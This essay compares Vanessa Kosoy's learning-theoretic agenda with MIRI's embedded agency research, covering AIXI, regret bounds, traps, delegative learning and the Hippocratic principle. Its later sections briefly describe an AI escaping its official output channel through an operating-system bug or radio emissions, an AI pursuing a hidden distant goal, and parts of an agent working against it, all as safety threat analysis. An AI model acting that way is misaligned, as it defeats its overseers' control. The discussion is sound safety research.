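# Desiderata-first learning theory versus deconfusion-first agent foundations as research strategies

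## What are the two strategies, and what problem do they share?

Agent foundations is theoretical research that aims to define agents mathematically. An agent is any system, human or machine, that has goals, models its surroundings and uses the model to plan. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI around 2000. Its members wanted to understand how an intelligent agent works before anyone built a dangerous one. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that "agent foundations" is a very broad umbrella. It covers her learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and restated in 2023, and the work of MIRI's researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on, smaller than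 that world and made of the same material.

Kosoy and the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant disagreed about where to begin. One example is a robot that must plan its movements around a room that also contains its own computer. Kosoy asks how well we can demand that such a robot perform. She writes the demand as a precise mathematical property, called a desideratum, and then looks for an algorithm that provably has it. This is the desiderata-first strategy. Demski and Garrabrant first ask what it means for the robot to choose. The robot will take only one action, and which action it takes is as much a fact about the room as the position of the furniture. They hold that nobody can yet say, even in theory, what optimisation means for such an agent, so any demand that the robot optimise well is unclear too. Their deconfusion-first strategy is to clarify the basic concepts and develop the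 right formalism from that work.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

Kosoy takes much of her language from learning theory, the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can do in a world it does not know at the start. A simple example is a gambler at a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays out a coin on 80 percent of pulls and the other on 20 percent, but the gambler does not know which is which.

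The *hypothesis class* is the set of possible worlds that a learner considers. The gambler's class has two members, "left is the good lever" and "right is the good lever". The *prior* is the probability that the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The gambler gives each one half. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A coin from the left lever is four times as likely if left is the good one, so a single coin raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent.

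*Regret* is how much less the learner scores than it would have scored had it known the true world from the start. A gambler who knew the machine's odds would expect 80 coins from 100 pulls. One who pulls the poor lever ten times expects 74, for a regret of 6. A regret bound, the main kind of guarantee in Kosoy's programme, is a proved upper limit on regret.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true world belongs to the hypothesis class. It fails if, for example, both levers pay out 60 percent of the time, because the gambler's list doesn't include that possibility. Each win on the left lever multiplies the odds for "left is the good lever" by four, and each loss divides them by four. Wins outnumber losses, so a gambler who keeps pulling left grows more and more certain that the lever pays out 80 percent of the time. This mistake costs the gambler nothing when the levers are equally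 good, but it could cost a great deal against an opponent who studies the gambler's habits.

Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that theorems guarantee a Bayesian learner's predictions will converge on what actually happens if one of its hypotheses is exactly right, but not if all of them are wrong. Assuming that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern recovers some guarantees, but Kosoy thinks realistic worlds do not behave that way.

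### AIXI and what it leaves out

Both strategies start from AIXI, a mathematical model that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is like the gambler, but its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) calls AIXI the starting point of her programme. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use it partly as a foil and partly as an inspiration.

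At each step $k$, AIXI sends out an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and this goes on until a final step $m$. The forum version of *Embedded Agency* gives the rule for picking the action:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program, run on a universal computer $U$, that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. It represents one hypothesis about how the world works. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its prior weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight, which builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The sum includes only programs whose output matches both the whole history so far and the future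 under consideration. Dropping the programs that have made a wrong prediction is Bayesian updating. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums average over what the world might send back, and the maxima pick the best available action at every later step. The result is the action with the highest expected reward.

No real agent could implement AIXI. One reason is that its rule is uncomputable, because it sums over all programs, including ones that run forever, and no algorithm can filter those out in general. Kosoy notes that the obvious fix, capping the computing resources each program may use, typically makes the agent computable but still hopelessly slow.

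AIXI also stands outside its world. It exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and say AIXI is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than anything it reasons about. Kosoy has a related complaint about how AIXI measures simplicity. AIXI rates a hypothesis by how briefly a program can describe the agent's own inputs. Physicists rate a theory by its equations for particles or fields, and the same theory would be much more complicated if written as a rule for the colours that reach one person's retina.

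Realizability also fails when an AIXI agent shares its world with another one. Every hypothesis in AIXI's class is computable and AIXI is not, so none of those hypotheses contains an AIXI. Each agent therefore faces an environment outside its own hypothesis class.

Kosoy gave Filan two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. First, the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is computationally bigger than any one of them and cannot be one of them. Second, if the agent had a prediction of its own behaviour, it might read the prediction and do the opposite. A reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* objected that a fractal contains exact miniatures of the whole, so a part can in principle represent everything, including itself. Another commenter replied that this works only for infinite objects, and real computers have finite memory.

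Researchers call the missing ingredient a "grain of truth", and are still working on how to supply it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes a descendant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents of its kind. It relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. Kosoy had already raised a difficulty with an earlier solution of this type. Many different reflective oracles exist, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as though a single designer had made them compatible.

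### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference between AIXI and a real agent with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant write that it makes them feel they really understand how he works.

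Emmy is playing real life, where she has no function to feed actions into and her decision is one of the events in the world. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can change how her own mind works, for better or worse. She is made of the same sort of parts as her surroundings, and some of her parts may start to work against her.

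From these complications Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems:

- Decision theory, in their usage, asks how an agent can pick the best action when it has no function from actions to outcomes, and may even be able to work out in advance which action it will take.
- The problem of embedded world-models is how to reason well about a world too large to fit inside the reasoner.
- Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or improves itself, and needs the result to go on serving the original goals.
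- Subsystem alignment is the task of keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing ends of their own, including parts that arise by accident when the agent searches through a large space of solutions.

"Embedded Agency" warns against treating these as separate topics. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, and the problem of the world's size then becomes a problem about choice, because it is no longer clear where her own output ends.

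Both sides agree on much of this diagnosis. Demski and Garrabrant observe that many theoretical guarantees fail when the true universe lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. Kosoy lists this among her key problems as nonrealizability, and cites Demski and Garrabrant's earlier work on AIXI's privileged view of its own inputs. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that Emmy will need a different type of reasoning, outside the standard Bayesian framework, and they try to find out what it could be. Kosoy instead sees a gap in learning theory, which she wants to fill with a new guarantee that an agent can meet even when none of its hypotheses is complete.

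The two strategies also classify problems differently. One example is a world containing someone who can predict what the agent will do. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a decision theory puzzle about choice. Kosoy told Filan that it is a special case of nonrealizability, because an agent cannot predict its own predictor, so a world with such a predictor cannot be among the agent's hypotheses. If she is right, a good enough theory of learning will solve much of what looks like a puzzle about choice. Otherwise, the guarantee will rest on an idea of choice that nobody has examined.

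### The people and the labels

Kosoy developed her best-known theory, infra-Bayesianism, with Alex Appel, who writes online as "Diffractor". In it, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst of them. A small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, also works on the learning-theoretic agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money to hire its third researcher. On the agent foundations side, Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director while it pursued the research on embedded agents. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) records that Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of forecasting how far each line of research would get that year. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and supplied some of the early puzzles about rational choice that both camps still use as tests.

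Steven Byrnes coined the term "desiderata-first" in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* to explain Kosoy's approach to readers who found the mathematics forbidding, contrasting it with "algorithms-first" work. An algorithms-first researcher picks an algorithm that might plausibly develop into a general intelligence and asks how to make it safe. Byrnes includes in this group most research on today's neural networks and his own work, which starts from the learning algorithms of the human brain. Later in the essay, he argues that the distinction is smaller than it first appears. He thinks he and Kosoy disagree more deeply about whether to address each known way an AI might go wrong directly, or to rule them all out indirectly by proving that the AI will score well.

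"Deconfusion" is MIRI's term. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) explained it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He added that solutions to MIRI's problems were never meant to show directly how to build a safe system, so the institute does not fit neatly into either of Byrnes's categories. The comparison between desiderata-first and deconfusion-first research is therefore an analyst's, since neither Byrnes nor Soares drew it.

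The people behind the two strategies cooperated. Kosoy started by posting her ideas on LessWrong, the web forum where MIRI's circle discussed its work. She was then invited to workshops, and MIRI later began to pay her; Filan introduced her in 2021 as one of its research associates. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, lists a $100,000 grant for the learning-theoretic agenda in *November 2020* (2020). *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the notice for an online discussion of her work, quotes MIRI praising infra-Bayesianism for the range of problems it seemed able to address. Demski and Byrnes both reviewed a draft of her 2023 restatement. When Filan asked why nonrealizability mattered for making AI safe, Kosoy's first reason was "just de-confusion" and her second was the wish for formal guarantees.

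## How does a research programme get from a performance guarantee to a safe agent?

Kosoy wants formal guarantees because she thinks people may get only one chance to build a very capable AI correctly, in which case trial and error would provide little evidence in advance. When she set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, she added that without an underlying theory it is hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. She therefore wants every mathematical assumption behind a design to be either proved or supported by strong evidence, like the evidence for the main conjectures of complexity theory.

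She does not expect the whole design to be rigorous. Some of the numbers in a risk estimate will have to come from studies of human brains, evolution, physics and weak AI systems. Engineers may also add heuristics, or unproven methods, as long as the safety argument doesn't depend on them. If a heuristic fails, the AI should be weak rather than dangerous.

### Guarantees before algorithms

In Kosoy's desiderata-first strategy, an algorithm serves mainly to prove that some agent could meet the performance guarantee, and she is happy to discard it afterwards. Her models of the world are also temporary, and start out grossly oversimplified. Once she has a solution inside such a model, she looks for one that works without the model's assumptions.

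Researchers can turn a performance guarantee into a safety guarantee by scoring the agent on safety. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example in which the objective is not to kill anyone, so a proof that an AI will score well is also a proof that it won't kill many people. Human values are too complicated to write down as a score, so much of Kosoy's work concerns agents that must learn from a person what to do or avoid. Byrnes suspects that such indirect arguments hide the hard part of the problem.

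Kosoy asks three questions about any guarantee, in a fixed order. The first is whether any algorithm, however slow, could learn enough from its observations to meet the guarantee. The second is weak feasibility, which allows the computing time to grow as a power of the number of hypotheses. The third is strong feasibility, which requires an algorithm that can handle the full space of hypotheses in reasonable time. For example, about a billion hypotheses take 30 bits to describe. A weakly feasible algorithm may examine them all, but a strongly feasible one has to find the right hypothesis in a time that grows only as a power of the number of bits.

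In 2018 theorists could prove strong feasibility only in narrow cases, such as worlds with few states. Kosoy saw deep learning as a sign that methods can sometimes work in practice even where theorists can't prove they are feasible. As far as anyone knows, training a neural network exactly is intractable in the general case, yet training works in practice. She is willing to propose designs that would need similar luck.

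Some of the questions on the way are philosophical ones that no experiment will settle, such as what it means for an imperfectly rational person to have values. For these, Kosoy proposes a "quasiscientific" test. A good answer is simple and agrees with intuition where intuition is reliable, in cases that are simple, familiar or thoroughly analysed. The theorist then applies the answer to new cases and checks whether the results come to seem right on reflection. The answer can be slightly vague. Kosoy expects "human values" to be definite enough for engineering, just as the sun's centre of mass is definite enough for astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

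### What it means to learn a class of worlds

In the standard setting, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, forever. It discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so a reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ as much as the same reward now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions on the basis of everything that has happened so far. If it brings in rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$, its expected utility in a world $\mu$ is

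$$\mathrm{EU}_\mu^{\pi}(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1, so an agent that gets the full reward at every step scores exactly 1. Regret is the gap between this score and that of the best policy for the same world:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi}(\gamma) = \max_{\pi'}\mathrm{EU}_\mu^{\pi'}(\gamma) - \mathrm{EU}_\mu^{\pi}(\gamma)$$

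As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent looks further ahead. Its horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma) = 0 \quad\text{for every } \mu\in\mathcal{H}$$

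The example of the gambler with two levers shows why the limit matters. Ten early pulls of the poor lever cost 6 coins, however long the game lasts. On the scale from 0 to 1, that is a regret of about 0.06 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.006 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the future is long enough, any fixed loss from experimenting becomes negligible.

The policy may depend on $\gamma$ but not on which world is the true one. Kosoy defined learnability this way in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where she called a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, a metapolicy. With a metapolicy, a class containing only one world is always learnable, whereas a single policy for all values of $\gamma$ may fail even on such a class.

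Statisticians call this kind of guarantee frequentist, since it holds in each possible world separately. A Bayes-optimal agent has a weaker guarantee, the best average score over the worlds in its prior. Kosoy proved that if a countable class is learnable at all, Bayes-optimal policies learn it, provided that the prior gives every member some weight. Proving that a class is learnable therefore also identifies an agent that meets the frequentist guarantee, if we ignore computing time. She also proved that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are.

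In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that good average performance across many possible worlds doesn't explain why an agent should do well in the one we live in. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some frequentist guarantee, one that holds in individual worlds rather than only on average, lies behind intelligence.

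A learnable class may still take a very long time to learn. In one of her examples, a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types the right password, and sends the agent back to the start after each wrong one. A 20-bit password contains very little information, but there are about a million possibilities, so the agent will need around half a million attempts on average. In simpler problems, such as slot machines, theorists have proved regret bounds that grow only as the square root of the information to be learned. The password game shows that no such bound holds in general, even in worlds where every mistake is reversible.

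### The two buttons

Other classes are not learnable at all. Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to heaven, where it gets reward 1 at every step, and the other sends it to hell, where it gets 0. In world X the button to heaven is A, and in world Y it is B. The agent cannot tell which button is which without pressing one, and if it waits longer than a minute it goes to hell anyway. The idea comes from Hutter's HeavenHell environment, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* also pairs with its mirror image.

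Take any policy that presses one of the buttons, and let $p$ be the probability that it presses A. An agent that knew which world it was in would score 1. In world X this policy scores $p$ on average, so its regret is $1-p$. In world Y it scores $1-p$, so its regret is $p$. The two regrets always add up to 1, and therefore

$$\max(1-p,\;p)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

This result does not depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. Even if the agent chooses a different $p$ for each $\gamma$, the two regrets still add up to 1, so they cannot both go to zero, and no family of policies learns the class.

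A Bayesian agent that gives world Y a probability of 60 percent and world X the other 40 percent will press B, which has a regret of 0 in Y and 1 in X. Its average regret is 0.4, the lowest possible with that prior. By the frequentist standard, it still fails completely in X. AIXI is in the same position, because its hypothesis class includes both worlds and no regret bound can cover the whole class.

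Hell is a trap because nothing the agent does later makes up for the loss. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy blames this failure on the usual way of defining guarantees, not on the agent. Her quasiscientific test supports this view, since the case is simple enough for intuition to be reliable, and few people would call an agent stupid for guessing wrong between two identical buttons.

Kosoy noticed in 2018 that, under this definition, whether an action counts as a trap depends on which part of the uncertainty the theorist treats as the agent's ignorance and which part as chance in the world. If a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads to heaven, there is one world instead of two, no agent can expect to score more than one half, and every policy that presses a button has zero regret. The trap has disappeared, although the agent is in the same predicament as before.

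Learning theorists have usually got around traps by changing the problem. Some assume that the world contains none. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or don't count damage from earlier episodes against the agent. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. This makes them unsuitable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless they can make their fatal mistakes in a sufficiently accurate simulation.

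### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's solution is to change the setting so that the agent can ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor, normally a human. The advisor picks from the same list of actions, and the agent observes what the advisor does and what happens next.

In her first version, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent knows neither the world nor the reward, and the advisor knows both. The advisor may make mistakes, as long as better actions are more likely than worse ones and serious errors are rare. How rare they must be depends on a parameter $\beta$, which measures the advisor's rationality. A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* worked out where Kosoy's condition on $\beta$ comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever it expects to lose more than $t^{-1/x}/\beta$ by acting alone, where $t$ is the length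 of the horizon and $x$ is some number. Over about $t$ steps, it loses around $t^{(x-1)/x}/\beta$ through its own mistakes. It delegates at most about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses around $1/\beta$ each time, for a total of $t^{2/x}/\beta$. The two losses are equal at $x = 3$, where both are $t^{2/3}/\beta$. For the loss to vanish at long horizons, $\beta$ must therefore grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

Another reader asked whether an advisor who sometimes errs would eventually press the wrong button. Kosoy answered that this risk exists at any given horizon, but that the advisor's policy depends on the horizon too, and the risk has to shrink to zero as the horizon grows, so the advisor must be more careful when more is at stake.

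The same theory covers what Kosoy calls corruption, when someone manipulates the advisor or tampers with the advice channel. She treats corruption as another trap, which the agent learns to avoid by watching an advisor who avoids it. This requires assuming that the advisor is extremely averse to corruption and acts as though the agent would do its worst from that moment on, which Kosoy called much too strong an assumption.

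*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also from 2017, no longer requires the advisor's most likely action to be the best one. It instead requires that the agent can see the reward and that the world is a finite Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Her 2019 paper gives the full proof for this setting. An advisor is "$\epsilon$-sane" if, in every state, it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

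Each of the agent's hypotheses is now a pair, consisting of a way the world might work and a way the advisor might behave in it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. It starts with equal belief in each of $N$ hypotheses and divides time into intervals.
2. At the start of an interval it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
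3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that are still in play. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The two-button class is learnable in this setting. If the agent is about to press A, it finds that a sane advisor would never do so under hypothesis Y, so it delegates. The advisor presses the right button, and the regret is zero. The agent succeeds only because the advisor already knew the answer, as Kosoy acknowledges. She wrote in her 2017 post that prior knowledge about the world limits the utility anyone can guarantee. She also proved a version of the result for advisors who are unsure about the world themselves. If the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent will eventually do as well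 as anyone could who started from those beliefs.

Kosoy proves a regret bound proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the agent needs the advisor for a much smaller share of the steps. The result also shows that the agent can do better than its advisor. In a casino where no lever does lasting harm, an advisor who pulls levers at random counts as sane. Always delegating to that advisor would average 50 coins per hundred pulls on the machine with the 80 and 20 percent levers, while a good learner would get close to 80.

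The bound contains a factor of slightly more than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon has to be over a million times longer for the bound to guarantee the same regret. A better proof might weaken this dependence, but in this form the theorem is of no practical use for an agent that needs many hypotheses to model the world. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2019), acknowledges many unrealistic simplifying assumptions and adds that Kosoy thinks the model already captures some of the most essential features of the problem.

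Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, asked in 2018 why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. An AI might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands over control, and a person who is sane in ordinary life may have no idea what to do next. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of the reasons for each action. Because the AI restricts itself to what the advisor might do, it would have to keep one too. A sensible advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how reactors work, so the AI wouldn't either. Taylor thought this was essentially a demand for transparency. Kosoy was content with that description, because the transparency would follow from the setting itself and wouldn't require a separate technique. She had no formal analysis of the idea at the time.

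### The Hippocratic principle

People sometimes fall into traps, which a sane advisor never does. Byrnes imagines a human who plays Russian roulette while she is in control and survives. An AI that trusted her example might have her play it repeatedly.

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a desideratum that allows for fallible humans. The Hippocratic principle says that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. She motivates it with a choice between running a Hippocratic AI and continuing to think about other designs. By the principle itself, running the AI is at least as good. Her formal version requires that, for every event $T$ at which one might measure the outcome,

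$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[V^{\upsilon}(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V^{\upsilon}(T)]\big)_{+}\Big]\le\epsilon$$

$\upsilon$ is a possible universe, which the formula weights by the AI's prior $\zeta$, and $V^\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the outcome from the user's point of view. The first inner term is what the user would achieve alone, and the second is what the AI would achieve. The plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, so the AI gets no credit for doing better than the user, which prevents it from gambling. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI would improve the outcome by 0.5 in one and worsen it by 0.3 in the other. The average change is a gain of 0.1, but the formula counts only the loss, which averages 0.15. The AI may go ahead only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.15.

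Kosoy also outlined a protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, that would satisfy the principle. The user works on a difficult task and keeps reporting a timeline, meaning how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by each future date if she carries on alone. The AI learns to predict both her actions and her later reports. If it chose whatever would make her most optimistic, it could end up raising her optimism by damaging her judgement. Kosoy therefore uses Taylor's idea of quantilization. A quantilizer picks from the top fraction of what some baseline, here the user, might have done anyway, rather than searching for the best of all possible actions.

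Byrnes works through an example with numbers. Suppose the user is 99 percent confident that she will not fail within the next hour, and that she is right about such things. Then at most 1 percent of the ways she might spend the hour lead into a trap. The AI draws five samples from its model of what she might do and carries out the one that should leave her most optimistic. At worst, it mistakes every trap for an excellent idea and chooses one whenever it appears in the sample. The chance of that is at most

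$$1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$$

The upper bound on the risk has thus risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent. More generally, if the user's own risk is $\epsilon$ and the AI picks from the best fraction $\phi$ of her possible actions, the AI's risk is at most $\epsilon/\phi$. An AI that searched without limit would have no such bound.

In the other 95 percent of cases, the AI probably does better than the user would have. Suppose she would finish the task 30 percent of the time on her own. At the maximum risk, the AI must raise her chances to about 31.5 percent in the cases without a trap just to match that. If it can show that it will do better, it takes over for the hour. The AI must pass this test again before each further hour, because the risks compound. Eight hours at the maximum risk add up to a 33 percent chance of disaster, compared with about 8 percent for the user alone.

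The timeline matters because people mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. If the AI considered only eventual success, most of the futures in which the user reports success might be ones in which something had corrupted her report. She can be much more confident that nothing will go wrong in the next hour, so a report at the end of the hour is probably honest. One commenter worried that an AI could pursue a distant goal of its own through a chain of harmless-looking hours. Kosoy replied that in each round the AI aims only at the user's assessment at the end of that round, so it has no goal that extends across the chain.

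The protocol makes weaker assumptions about the user than delegative reinforcement learning does. She may fall into traps, but she has to know roughly how often. The guarantee is also weaker, since the AI may fail as often as she would have. Kosoy conceded that a chess program of this kind would play far better than its user but worse than an unconstrained one, and so might lose to an AI without such constraints.

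### Is success in every world the right demand?

Taylor also objected to the demand for a frequentist guarantee. Kosoy had speculated that humanity avoids traps mainly because one person or a small group can rarely ruin everything, so each human life can serve as another trial. Taylor answered that people avoid some traps by thinking. For example, nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting wars. Dealing with CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, required scientific and political knowledge that no one is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime.

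Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent does not know the true world at the start, and that this does not determine how it reasons. A learner can use what it already knows and need not try every bad idea. Taylor continued the objection with the example of posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts on it. If the agent saw a 5 percent chance that nuclear war would be beneficial, it would have a 5 percent chance of starting one each time it drew a new hypothesis. If its beliefs stayed the same, war would be more likely than not after 14 draws. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis before that, because its mostly peaceful behaviour would lose value quickly if the hypothesis were true. She offered this as a conjecture, and it assumes that the evidence arrives before the irreversible choice, which does not happen in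 the two-button panel.

Kosoy used that panel to challenge Taylor, asking which assumption should rule out one of the two worlds. Taylor would not rule out either. She proposed giving up asymptotic optimality, the requirement that regret vanish in the limit, and building something more like AIXI, which has no guarantee of doing well across a broad class of worlds. She thought asymptotic optimality might suit limited problems, but not decisions that steer a civilisation.

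Kosoy had two main reasons for resisting. First, she suspected that an agent can approach Bayes-optimality in reasonable time only for certain learnable classes, though she had no proof in 2018. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* stated that when the environment may contain traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, and so almost certainly intractable, for a small number of simple hypotheses. Second, a Bayesian agent can do terribly in a particular world. If it thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and find out otherwise, a problem Kosoy calls Bayesian paranoia. The scientists who first experimented with electricity could not have proved that they wouldn't destroy the world, and she suspects that some of their optimism is part of rationality itself.

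Taylor thought evolution could explain why our own prior suits our world, since evolution tried out many priors. But she came to agree that we still need to explain why some simple prior works well here, even for creatures with little computing power. Bayesian theory does not prove that such a prior must exist. Taylor preferred to look for the reason in physics, such as the fact that most local actions have local effects that soon die away. When Kosoy sketched a prior that favours worlds where the agent can learn, Taylor called it a hack, like assuming that things "magically end up lower than you expected" instead of having a theory of gravity.

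Taylor had the better argument on the panel, because no agent can do more than make its best guess. Kosoy's question about why guesses work so well in the real world is still a good one, and neither of them had a theory that answered it. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, nobody has a good model of what an agent should do when its world may contain traps, and infra-Bayesianism does not provide one.

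One of several proposals in Kosoy's 2023 restatement moves partway towards Taylor's position. It considers "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and observe the results. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so such an agent can learn about computation by trial and error, and a frequentist guarantee makes sense for that learning. The agent can then use what it learns to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in the outside world, where there are traps. Another proposal starts from a set of actions known to be safe. By exploring these, the agent may discover that other actions are safe, and then explore those. The theorist compares the agent's performance only with the best policy it could have reached this way, so the guarantee does not require it to have tried actions it didn't know were safe.

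### What lies outside the guarantee

All these theorems concern the actions that an agent sends through its official output channel, but a real AI is also a physical machine. It might exploit a bug in its operating system to get onto the internet, or switch its memory on and off in a pattern that emits radio signals. These effects are not actions in the theorems' sense, so a regret bound does not limit them. The theory also assumes that delegating an action to a human advisor has the same consequences as the agent taking it, but the advisor will at least remember having acted.

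Kosoy compares the problem to computer security, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Engineers would have to check separately that the real system matches the model. In 2018 she proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. If the cryptography holds and physics contains no surprises, the computation can have a useful effect on the outside world only through the official channel. But the technique is extremely slow, so a safe AI that used it might fall far behind unsafe competitors. Her alternative was to verify a detailed physical model of the hardware and software, and prove that very little information can leak out. She would also need an argument that so small a leak cannot do serious harm, and she did not yet know what form it would take.

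## What does it mean to clear up a confusion, and when does the mathematics start?

A regret bound covers only what an agent does through its output channel, because the theorem behind it assumes that the agent is cleanly separated from its world. MIRI's researchers thought that nobody yet understood agents without this separation, and that the first job was to clear up the confusion. In his November 2018 update, Soares explains what clearing up a confusion involves with an example from his childhood.

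At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The subtraction seems to show that 8 equals 0. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he was no longer confused. He wasn't a better mathematician than they were, but he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

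Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Suppose we add eight new members to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new members with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number $n$ with $n+8$. No member is left over, so the larger collection is the same size as the original. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Taking away every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, but taking away the even numbers leaves infinitely many, even though the two collections removed are the same size. The child's question was puzzling only because it assumed that infinity can be subtracted like an ordinary number.

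Soares sees a similar change in discussions of AI risk. In 1998, he writes, people kept coming back to remarks such as "we could just unplug it", but by 2018 a fourteen-year-old could get past them by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This example is more open to dispute than the Cantor example, because no theorem shows that the earlier remarks were nonsense.

Soares's other cases concern people who understood something long before they could pass it on. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects, guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and found a mathematical language for it. Soares says Maxwell needed three lines, but Maxwell's 1865 version had twenty equations, which later physicists condensed.

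Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus about nineteen centuries before anyone could teach it as a method. He proved, for instance, that a slice of a parabola has four thirds of the area of a certain triangle inside it, by adding smaller and smaller triangles. But he needed a new argument for each shape, whereas a student today can apply one rule to all of them. Soares concludes that both fields began to grow quickly only after someone had formalised the intuitions, because researchers could then share them accurately.

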